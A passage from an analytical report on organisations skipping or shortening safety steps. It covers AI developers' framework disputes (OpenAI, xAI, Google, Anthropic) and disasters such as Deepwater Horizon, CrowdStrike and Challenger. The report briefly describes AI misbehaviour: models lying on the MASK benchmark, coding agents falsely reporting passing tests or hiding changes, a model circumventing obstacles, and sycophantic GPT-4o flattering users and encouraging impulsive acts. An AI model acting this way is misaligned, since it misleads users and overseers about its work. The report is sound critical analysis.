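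The text favours the critics, because OpenAI put the condition in its explanation of the danger and left it out of the list of requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which appeared earlier, treats cyber capability as a trigger for misalignment safeguards, so the critics did not invent their reading for this dispute. OpenAI's reading also has some support, because the explanation suggests that OpenAI had an autonomous model in mind.

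Some accounts of the dispute refer to safeguards missing before the model's release, but the rule in the table covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, so a strict reading could put the breach earlier. OpenAI does not say how many employees used the model, but it describes a large monitoring system that covers all internal use of Codex through standard tools. It concedes that this system, which reviews the model's actions after they happen, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Under the critics' reading of the rule, OpenAI's description suggests that the company did not meet it.

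OpenAI's exemption depended on the assumption that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitutes and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. Other results in the same system card are mixed. OpenAI observed "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks on computer networks, and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a set from the security company Irregular.

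OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it applied the cyber safeguards as a precaution. It could not measure autonomy well either, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the misalignment safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the disputed wording would not have mattered. The Midas Project also argues that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This seems right, since outsiders cannot object beforehand if a company waits until the launch documents to explain what it meant.

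The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under the California law. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project complained in September that OpenAI had not published GPT-5.6's or GPT-6 Astra's risk tiers under the new framework, including the tier for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" of its compliance and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

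The critics add that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. The main categories in the 2025 text do not include one, but OpenAI lists autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as research subjects, so it had not ignored the danger altogether.

### xAI and the honesty threshold for Grok Code Fast 1

In August 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published a framework with an unusually clear limit on deployment: a model's dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on the MASK benchmark. MASK records a model's answer to a neutral question, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer when given a reason to lie. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK.

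According to Gallagher, xAI's position was that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes slightly different wording from the model card, in which xAI argued that the MASK results did not "pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Here xAI accepts the result but dismisses its importance, without claiming that the framework contained an exemption. xAI also argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons.

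xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) makes the company's argument about use harder to accept. In it, xAI acknowledges that people can use the model for general chat and gives this as a reason for running most of the tests run on Grok 4. The company therefore considered general use likely enough to justify testing, but too unlikely for a bad result to matter.

The assumption is also doubtful for people who use the model only to write code. A coding agent can falsely report that its program passed every test, or hide a change it was told not to make. Gallagher suggests that the risk of losing control may be greater when a model acts through software tools than when it only chats. MASK uses artificial situations, so it may predict little about coding. That would have been a reason for xAI to measure how often the model misreports its own work and to publish the result alongside the MASK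 score.

If the framework contained no exception for coding models, this was a departure from it, and the clearest of the four cases. xAI still released the model. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the limit, which makes sense only if she means the dishonesty rate. For Grok 4 Fast, released between the two, Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with step-by-step reasoning switched on and 63% with it off. Grok 4 Fast therefore met the limit only if the limit applied to the better mode alone. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI judged the model's overall risk of misuse and loss of control to be low.

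xAI (2025) kept deception of users among the behaviours it watches for in the framework it issued that December. It has also continued to report MASK scores, as in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), where it corrected the result five days after first publishing the card.

### Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

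When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, Google said additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the update was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was probably already running on this newer model, in which case users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

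That inference is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. A company can prepare two releases in the same month without one running on the other. Comparing Deep Think with the ordinary version of Gemini 3 Pro also exaggerates the jump, because extra reasoning time raises scores by itself. In November 2025, Google reported 45.1% for the previous version of Deep Think. The increase to 84.6% is still large, but a puzzle score doesn't measure how much a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks has changed.

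Google's first answer, even if accurate, does not settle the matter. The quoted rule depends on what an update can do, so a system that performed much better would still need evaluation even if its underlying model was unchanged. The second answer may settle it, if the additional evaluations covered the severe risks in the framework. In that case Google followed this rule, and not publishing the results at the time would matter only if another rule called for publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluations covered those risks, because Google's reply does not describe what it tested. A short note at launch listing the old results Google relied on and the new tests it had run would have answered most of the criticism.

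### The timing of Anthropic's risk discussion for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's case depends on when a duty to publish began. Version 3.0 of its policy, in force in early 2026, set out two situations in which the company had to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk analysis. The first was when it "publicly" deployed a model that it judged significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. The second was when it determined that a model used only inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It then had 30 days to publish.

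Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, 42 days later, the company announced the model, gave a limited group of organisations access to it, and published the discussion in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

Critics argue that Anthropic published the discussion too late under the rule on public deployment. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic appeared to treat the limited release in April as public, but some outside partners already had access by then. The critics reason that if a release to selected organisations is public, the earlier release to selected partners was public too. The opposing view is that "public" means open to anyone. On this reading, Mythos Preview had not been publicly deployed, so Anthropic published the discussion before it had to.

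Anthropic confirms the critics' claim that it deployed the model internally and then released it to "a small set of external customers". The report gives no date for that release, so it doesn't confirm the length of any delay. The critics' argument from consistency is fairly strong, but the policy covers internal use and public release without mentioning limited outside access, and neither reading handles that case well.

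The case under the 30-day rule is weaker. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether this was a significant additional risk depends on whether "significant" means large in absolute terms or clearly greater than before. If the rule did apply, the discussion was about 12 days late for a determination made on 24 February, but on time for one made after 8 March.

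An earlier discussion would have given the first customers some useful information. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, and that the company had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic may have warned those customers privately. The report would have helped them less with dangers to their own systems, because Anthropic left out risks from external use, reasoning that the model was not generally available.

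Anthropic changed the rule on internal models in version 3.1, which it published on 2 April, five days before the announcement. The rule now covered new models that posed significant risks beyond those of models in an earlier Risk Report, instead of beyond those of its public models. This change could not excuse a deadline that had already passed. Version 3.0 had also set no date by which Anthropic must decide whether the rule covered an internal model, so the company could meet the 30-day deadline and still publish months after its staff had begun using a model if it made that decision late.

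## Skipping a step to save time

A team that skips a step to save time usually accepts that the step applies to its project but claims that anything it might learn from the step would not be worth the wait. Some projects have skipped steps for this reason without harm, but a team can't know beforehand that its project will be one of them. It has to weigh the time saved against the harm the step could prevent.

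### What delay costs

Delay can do harm. If a tool helps doctors spot dangerous drug combinations, each extra week of testing is another week they work without it. A security company that holds back an update leaves its customers exposed to any attack the update would have blocked. Slow steps also take up staff and computers, and a month spent on a test that rarely finds problems may leave too little time for one that often does.

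The harm from a delay is easy to exaggerate. If a release is delayed by two weeks, users usually lose only two weeks of benefit, because they still get the rest later. A test adds no delay if it runs while another task is holding up the release. Sometimes a developer can let a small group use the product while testing continues.

A rough comparison is possible. Skipping a step makes sense if

C > p × d × H

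Here C is the total cost of the delay, p is the chance that the product has a serious fault that every other check will miss, d is the chance that this step would find the fault in time, and H is the harm the fault would do.

Suppose a two-week test would cost a developer $4 million in revenue and its users $1 million in lost benefits. The test has a 1 in 1,000 chance (p × d) of preventing an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. On average, it prevents $20 million of harm, four times the $5 million cost of the delay, so it is worth running.

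The calculation may be different for the developer. If it would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, the test saves it $2 million on average and costs it $4 million, so skipping the test is profitable. Therefore, when the team deciding gets most of the benefit and other people bear most of the risk, someone with no stake in the deadline should check the team's estimates.

In this example, 999 out of 1,000 teams would run the test and prevent nothing. A slow check that finds little can therefore still be worth running, though some slow checks are useless. Whether a check is worth running depends on p × d, the chance that it prevents the accident, which nobody can estimate reliably for a new AI model. A team can instead calculate the break-even point, C divided by H, which here is 1 in 4,000. To justify skipping the check, it then has to argue that the chance of preventing the accident is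 lower than that.

### Deepwater Horizon: a cement test cancelled on the day of the blowout

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and explosions on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. BP had designed the well and directed the work, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton pumped in the cement to seal the bottom. The US government's inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, described the events in a chapter titled *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* and in the more detailed *Chief Counsel's Report*.

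BP skipped a cement evaluation log, also called a cement bond log. Technicians run this test by lowering instruments into the well's steel pipe, sending out sound signals and measuring the pipe's response, which depends on how well cement has filled the space around it. A team from the oil-services company Schlumberger was on the rig to run the test, but BP had told them it would need the log only if fluid leaked into the surrounding rock during cementing. At a 7:30 meeting that morning, BP's engineers concluded that no fluid had leaked, and they sent the team home. The technicians left at about 11:15 a.m., and the first explosion happened at about 9:49 p.m.

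The log would have cost about $128,000, and skipping it probably saved eight hours of rig time, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report*. BP said it skipped the log because the cementing had gone well. But the lack of leaks showed only that the cement had not escaped into the rock. The cement could still have flowed unevenly around the pipe, mixed with drilling mud, or lost the nitrogen bubbles that kept it light. BP's own technical guidance did not treat the lack of leaks as evidence of a good seal. The engineers had been so worried about leaks that they judged success almost entirely by whether any occurred.

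Even so, the log might not have prevented the blowout. It could not have measured the cement inside the lowest section of pipe, where the investigators think the oil and gas probably entered. It also works better once cement has fully set. But the oil and gas could not have reached that section unless the cement outside the pipe had also failed, and the log might have shown that failure, at least higher up.

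Most operators would not have run the log at that stage either. The chief counsel's team still concluded that BP should have run it or checked the cement another way, because the cementing was unusually difficult and the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier inside the well. BP planned to replace much of the heavy mud holding back the oil with lighter seawater before adding another barrier. A common shortcut can therefore be unreasonable when a team has already removed its other protections.

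By October 2010, BP had taken a $32.2 billion charge for the spill, according to *Panel Finds Halliburton At Fault for Flawed Cement in BP Oil Well* (Claims Journal, 2010). If the rig and its services cost roughly $1 million a day, the log and the eight hours together would have cost about $460,000. The log would then have been worth running if it had at least a 1 in 70,000 chance of preventing the blowout, even without counting the deaths. BP's engineers could not have known the eventual bill, but if they had expected a tenth of it, a 1 in 7,000 chance would still have justified the log.

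The same arithmetic would justify almost any additional check on a deepwater well, and a crew can't run them all. It makes more sense to start with whatever reduces risk most for the time it takes. At Macondo, that may have been setting a plug higher in the well before removing the mud, which the National Commission considered an available option.

Without the log, BP relied on one other direct check of the cement, the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for fluid flowing in. The readings repeatedly showed an inflow, but the crew and BP's supervisors found other explanations and declared the test a success. They might have explained away a bad log too, although two different warnings would have been harder to dismiss than one.

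Skipping the log was one of many shortcuts. The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk when a less risky alternative was available. Seven saved time, and it was unclear whether the other two did. For example, Halliburton finished pumping the cement over an hour before a 48-hour stability test was due to end, even though several earlier tests had indicated that the cement was unstable. BP also used 6 centralizers instead of the 21 in Halliburton's calculations. These devices hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. John Guide, who led BP's well team, noted that the extra ones would take ten hours to install, but he also feared that parts of them would come loose in the well. The commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly chosen a riskier option to save money. It found no evidence that anyone had analysed how the decisions together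 affected the risk.

The commission accepted a faster method if the company had shown it to be equally safe, and said that a team with no time for such an analysis should consider only proven alternatives. This test is stricter than the formula, which allows some extra risk for a large enough benefit. The stricter test seems right when a company saves the money and its contractors' workers face the danger.

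US regulations already set a similar standard for exceptions, but it achieved little at Macondo. BP asked to place a cement plug 3,300 feet below the sea floor, when the normal limit was 1,000 feet. The regulator could allow this only if it was at least as safe as the usual method. An official approved the request in under 90 minutes, and the commission could not establish what, if anything, he had done to check that the plan was safe enough.

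### Starliner: testing the mission in sections

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. AmericaSpace (2020) explains that the capsule had set its mission clock incorrectly from its Atlas V rocket before the final countdown. After the capsule separated from the rocket, its software behaved as though the mission had reached a different stage and did not carry out the right manoeuvres on time. The capsule could not reach the station, but it landed safely.

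Boeing had tested the software in sections and had not run the whole journey from launch to docking in a single test. John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, told reporters in February 2020 that a full run would have taken more than 25 hours and that his team had thought it more logical to test smaller pieces. He denied that anyone had knowingly taken a shortcut. Boeing also said it had followed all the test procedures NASA required, and NASA had cleared the flight, HeraldNet reported. If so, Boeing followed its protocol, and the weakness was in the test plan itself, which an audit for compliance alone would not have caught.

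The full test would almost certainly have exposed the clock error if it had used realistic timing data from the rocket. A simulation that continued past separation would then have shown the capsule missing its first engine burn. A complete run with a perfect artificial clock would not have revealed the error. Inter Press Service reports that the flight's review team called for an end-to-end test before each mission with as much of the real flight hardware as possible. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* reports that Boeing promised to run both long phases of the mission, launch to docking and docking to landing, in full before each future flight.

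AVweb's *NASA, Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review* notes that Boeing agreed to repeat the flight at no cost to taxpayers. Boeing set aside $410 million to cover it, a very high price for saving a day or so of testing. Unlike the developer in the earlier example, Boeing bore much of the financial loss itself, so a conflict between its interests and other people's does not explain the decision well. It seems more likely that its engineers underestimated how often faults appear only when separate pieces run together.

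NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, called the problems a good example of "why we test". This is a fair point in Boeing's favour, since the flight was itself a test with nobody on board, and leaving out an early check is less dangerous when a later one can fail without hurting anyone. But a test flight is an expensive way to find a timing error, and engineers found the second coding error only because the clock problem led them to review the software for other phases of the flight.

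### Titan: classification and the speed of innovation

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Operators of passenger submersibles usually have them classed, which means that an independent organisation checks the vessel's design, construction and later condition against published standards. OceanGate decided against this and defended its decision in a 2019 blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* The company argued that approving a new type of design could take several years, and that having to educate outsiders about every innovation before trying it would prevent rapid progress. It also argued that operators' mistakes cause most marine accidents, so classing would not address the main danger.

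The first argument had some truth in it. Established standards did not cover a hull like Titan's, and outside review would have been slow because somebody would have had to develop them. But engineers also had less experience of how such a novel hull might fail, which made outside review more valuable.

The second argument has a flaw that applies to safety rules generally. If most vessels in the accident statistics have already passed checks for mechanical faults, operators' mistakes will cause most of the remaining accidents. The statistics could then show that the checks work, but they are little help in estimating how often an unchecked vessel will break.

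The submersible Titan imploded during a dive in June 2023, killing all five people on board. US Coast Guard investigators concluded that the deaths were preventable (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). Sea Technology's *USCG Report* lists the main causes they identified as OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. The investigators also described a workplace where managers suppressed safety concerns. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that the chief executive, Stockton Rush, ignored repeated warnings.

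Classification would probably have prevented this dive, either because the hull would have failed the review or because OceanGate would have had to change it. This isn't certain, because OceanGate ignored warnings from people it knew and might also have ignored a classification society's refusal. The investigators also found that off-season storage had probably weakened Titan's hull. A single certificate issued when the vessel was new would not have dealt with this, but the regular inspections that come with classification might have.

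OceanGate did have a compensating measure, something done in place of a skipped step to serve the same purpose. Sensors monitored the hull during dives to give early warning of damage. But according to PortNews, the company did not investigate structural anomalies from earlier dives. This kind of measure can work only if someone is required to act on the readings and stop using the vessel when they look wrong.

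Rush was piloting Titan and died with his passengers, so he had a strong personal reason to want a safe hull. His case is a warning against relying too heavily on who bears the risk. People can misjudge a danger they share, and Rush's passengers depended on his judgement.

### CrowdStrike: an update that went to everyone at once

CrowdStrike had a much stronger argument for speed. Its Falcon security software runs on customers' computers and looks for attacks. The company sent out two types of update. New versions of the program went through automated tests, use inside the company and release to early adopters, and customers could then choose which of their machines got them first. Rapid Response Content, which the program uses to recognize new threats, did not go through these stages, as The Stack explains. CrowdStrike said it used this type of update to respond to threats "at operational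 speed" (quoted in Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*). If attackers are already exploiting a weakness, a day of testing could leave thousands of companies unprotected.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update of the second type. A program called the Content Validator should have rejected it, but a bug let it through. When computers loaded the file, Falcon tried to read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them needed repair by hand, and it took until 29 July to get about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors back online, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

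A staged rollout would very probably have contained the damage. The fault crashed machines as soon as they loaded the file, so CrowdStrike would have seen it in the first group within minutes. If the company had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, the fault might have crashed around 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million, which would still have been a serious failure. A slower fault, such as one that gradually filled a disk, could have passed through the first stage unnoticed.

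The urgency argument was also weaker for this update than for the category as a whole. CrowdStrike (2024) said the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, which is useful but could probably have waited an hour. CrowdStrike had based its exemption on file type, so the update went out as fast as one meant to stop an attack in progress. An exemption available only when someone confirms that an attack is under way would have kept most of the benefit of speed.

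As with Starliner, nobody had to break a rule, because the exemption was part of the normal process. CrowdStrike's customers suffered much of the harm from the outage, but the company's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that it later upgraded its tests and added more deployment layers and acceptance checks for this kind of content.

### GPT-4o: a week of testing before release

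GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. According to Windows Central, the Post's sources also said that OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before the safety team ran its tests.

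OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its safety team. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that the company had squeezed the timetable to meet the launch date. The same person says in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* that this was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI also said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks. Their work may have filled some of the gaps, though the number of experts doesn't show how long they had or what they tested.

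Shortening a test, unlike omitting it, breaks a protocol only if the test then falls below a minimum length or standard that the protocol sets, and the reports don't identify such a rule. According to the Post, many employees expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought. A fixed launch date also makes a bad result harder to accept. If the tests had found a problem, OpenAI would have had to postpone a public launch or argue that the result didn't matter.

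How much a shorter test misses depends on how long problems take to find. TechBriefly (2025) relays claims from unnamed sources that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, an earlier model, and that concerning capabilities came to light only after two. Suppose testers take two months on average to find a certain dangerous capability, and are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance that they find it within t days is then

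1 − e^(−t/60)

One team has about an 11% chance of finding the problem after one week and about a 95% chance after six months. Eight teams working separately for a week would have about a 61% chance. A company that wants to release sooner can therefore make up for some of the lost testing time by paying for more testers.

These percentages are only illustrative, since the claim about two months is second-hand and concerns a single model. Testers have also become faster. When anonymous testers complained in April 2025 that they had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model, the company responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This is plausible for dangers that testers already know how to measure, but automation helps less with a capability that nobody has thought to look for. There is no public evidence that a longer evaluation of GPT-4o would have found a dangerous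 capability covered by the framework, so the case for more time rests on the risk OpenAI took.

### GPT-4o's April 2025 update: doubts that OpenAI overruled

In a later problem with GPT-4o, OpenAI overruled the result of a check carried out by people. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

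Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed "slightly off". OpenAI went ahead because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. It had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. The company later acknowledged that going ahead was the wrong decision.

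OpenAI said it released the update because the results were favourable, so this was not simply a rush to save time. Still, users already had a working version of GPT-4o, so postponing the update for a week to find out what the testers meant would have withheld only a modest improvement. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a rare harmful effect could have reached many of them.

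The testers' warning was vague, and a company that stopped every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little. But the favourable results, like the lack of leaks at Macondo, were evidence about a different question. People may well prefer a model that flatters them, so a sycophantic model can score highly in a trial that measures what users like.

OpenAI could at least reverse its decision quickly, because the model ran on its own servers. That makes a mistaken release less harmful than it would be if outsiders could download the model's files and keep them. The reversal didn't undo any harm to people who relied on the model's advice during those days.

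### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late report

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 raised a different issue, because the company said it had done the tests and only had to publish the report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* on 9 April that no model card had appeared. Google had told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release, including with "assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, a Google product leader, told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

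Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In the 2023 promise, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than existing models. The text that Nolan and Kahn quote gives no deadline, so whether three weeks was too long is open to interpretation. The critics' reading fits the purpose of the reports better, because people need to know about a model's dangers when they start using it. Calling the release experimental doesn't change this if the public can already use the model.

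If Google's account is correct, the delay did not make the model more dangerous, because Google's staff had the test results and could act on them. Only outsiders had to wait three weeks for the results. Skipping a test is usually worse, because then the developer doesn't know about the danger either.

Outsiders, though, cannot tell the two apart until the report appears. Google also did not make clear in its reply to Nolan and Kahn whether it had given the model to government testers in Britain or the United States, as it had done in Britain with earlier Gemini models. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, argued that companies that cannot meet even their basic reporting commitments are releasing models too quickly.

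Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published late, releasing the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after the tool itself. A full report takes time to write, but a developer that has finished its tests can list them in a short note on release day, as Google could have done for its Deep Think update. The developer could not honestly publish that note without having done the tests.

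## Skipping a step because nothing has gone wrong so far

When a team has skipped a step several times without harm, that record is some evidence that the step is unnecessary, but usually much weaker evidence than the team thinks. The team can cite the record as a reason to skip the step again, arguing that something would have gone wrong by now if the step mattered.

Skipping a step without consequences can change what people regard as dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, a term she introduced to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An unsafe practice comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed it, and people misread or overlook the warning signs, sometimes for years. They can end up taking a large risk without knowing it, because each departure from the procedure is only slightly worse than the last one they accepted.

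### Challenger: how damage to the seals became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in its right booster. Each booster consisted of steel segments stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first, and putty shielded them from the heat. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. When it did, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

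| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring in a field joint | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Damage to main rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted that some erosion might recur |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed main rings, and heat had reached a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
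| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; its backup had lost 0.032 | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |

The 1984 decision to accept erosion had some engineering support. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. But this left a margin of only about 5%, and the calculation assumed that the main ring sealed. When a main ring failed to seal in April 1985, it lost nearly twice the calculated maximum.

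One of NASA's safety checks probably made the damage more common. Before a flight, technicians blew air between the rings to confirm that they sealed. The putty could hide a bad seal at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure, but this blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As the test pressure in the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA had also changed its brand of putty, so the pressure may not explain the whole increase. Engineers at both organisations knew about the holes but wanted proof that the rings sealed.

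### Two kinds of waiver

NASA had already waived a more basic requirement, which was to have a backup wherever a single failure could destroy the shuttle. By 1982, tests had shown that the joint flexed under pressure and could leave the second ring too loose to seal. NASA therefore reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, and a headquarters official signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers later said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which the official denied.

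The waiver described the danger correctly, but the people who approved it didn't fully believe the description. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, testified that he had expected a working backup in all but extreme cases. Thiokol and NASA managers still relied on the second ring when they judged whether damage to the first was acceptable.

In July 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the shuttle boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row. Under NASA's definition, a constraint was to stay in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy explained that for each flight his team checked whether the latest booster damage was within its experience and whether earlier tests still supported flying. A review like this gets easier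 to pass as the damage gets worse, because each bad result widens the range of damage that counts as within experience.

The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, but a field joint failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why a result that discredited the analysis of the nozzle joint had not cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints. Mulloy answered that the nozzle ring had probably been faulty from the start and that a low-pressure leak check had missed it, whereas technicians already checked the field joints at high pressure. This reasonably explained the nozzle failure, but it did not address the unreliable backup seal in the field joints, which Thiokol's engineers considered the greater danger.

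By Challenger's last flight, even the waiver was missing from the records. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, though nobody had fixed it. Asked why, Thiokol manager Brian Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal, but staff mistakenly marked the problem closed five days before the launch, and the constraint did not appear in the flight's readiness review.

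### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap as a joint opens. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

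Some evidence also weighed against a delay. Soot had passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, and two tests with cold gas suggested that a ring at 30°F would seal before the joint opened. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for a delay, admitted that he could not quantify his concern. Mulloy later told the Presidential Commission that he had objected to Thiokol proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, the company recommended launching.

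Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night his team found itself trying to prove that they would fail. A clean record can shift the burden of proof in this way. The engineers had to argue against the record of 24 flights, even though none of those flights had been nearly so cold.

The managers had also, misleadingly, compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. Across all 24 flights, by the commission's count, which matches the damage to field joints, rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose where to divide the flights with hindsight,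 but tests on cold rubber had also suggested before the accident that low temperatures increased the risk.

NASA's managers largely followed their procedures. The Presidential Commission found that the readiness review was carried out "in a procedural sense", and Mulloy maintained that launching in the cold broke no launch rule and needed no waiver. There were lapses. NASA's rules required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, but the officials who approved the launch knew nothing of the constraint or its six waivers. The commission was also surprised that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion on 27 January. An auditor checking only for signatures would still have found many of them, but the waivers only recorded who had accepted the danger and did not require anyone to reduce it.

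### Columbia: foam strikes as a maintenance problem

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles throughout the programme's 22 years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003) lists the normalization of deviance in the Challenger and Columbia accidents among the subjects the board studied.

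The launch video showed foam striking Columbia in a way nobody had seen before. Some engineers wanted photographs of the shuttle in orbit, but managers did not authorise them because they expected to repair any damage after landing. The investigation board concluded that the managers had settled on this view long before any analysis began. Photographs might not have saved the crew. The managers were also convinced that nothing could be done about serious damage, but they had not studied the question.

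NASA learned too narrow a lesson from Challenger. The Columbia accident board thought that Challenger had made managers watch for strong signals from the boosters and main engines and pay less attention to foam. Managers still took the survival of past flights as evidence that the next one would be safe, as they had before Challenger.

A run of safe flights had also influenced how NASA managed the shuttle. A 1995 review called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system", which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later disputed. NASA relied on this description when it handed more responsibility to a contractor, and it stopped giving each flight's anomalies the attention that an experimental vehicle needs. The programme also cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. Changes like these resulted from cuts as well as complacency, since the shuttle's budget and workforce had both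 shrunk by over 40% in a decade.

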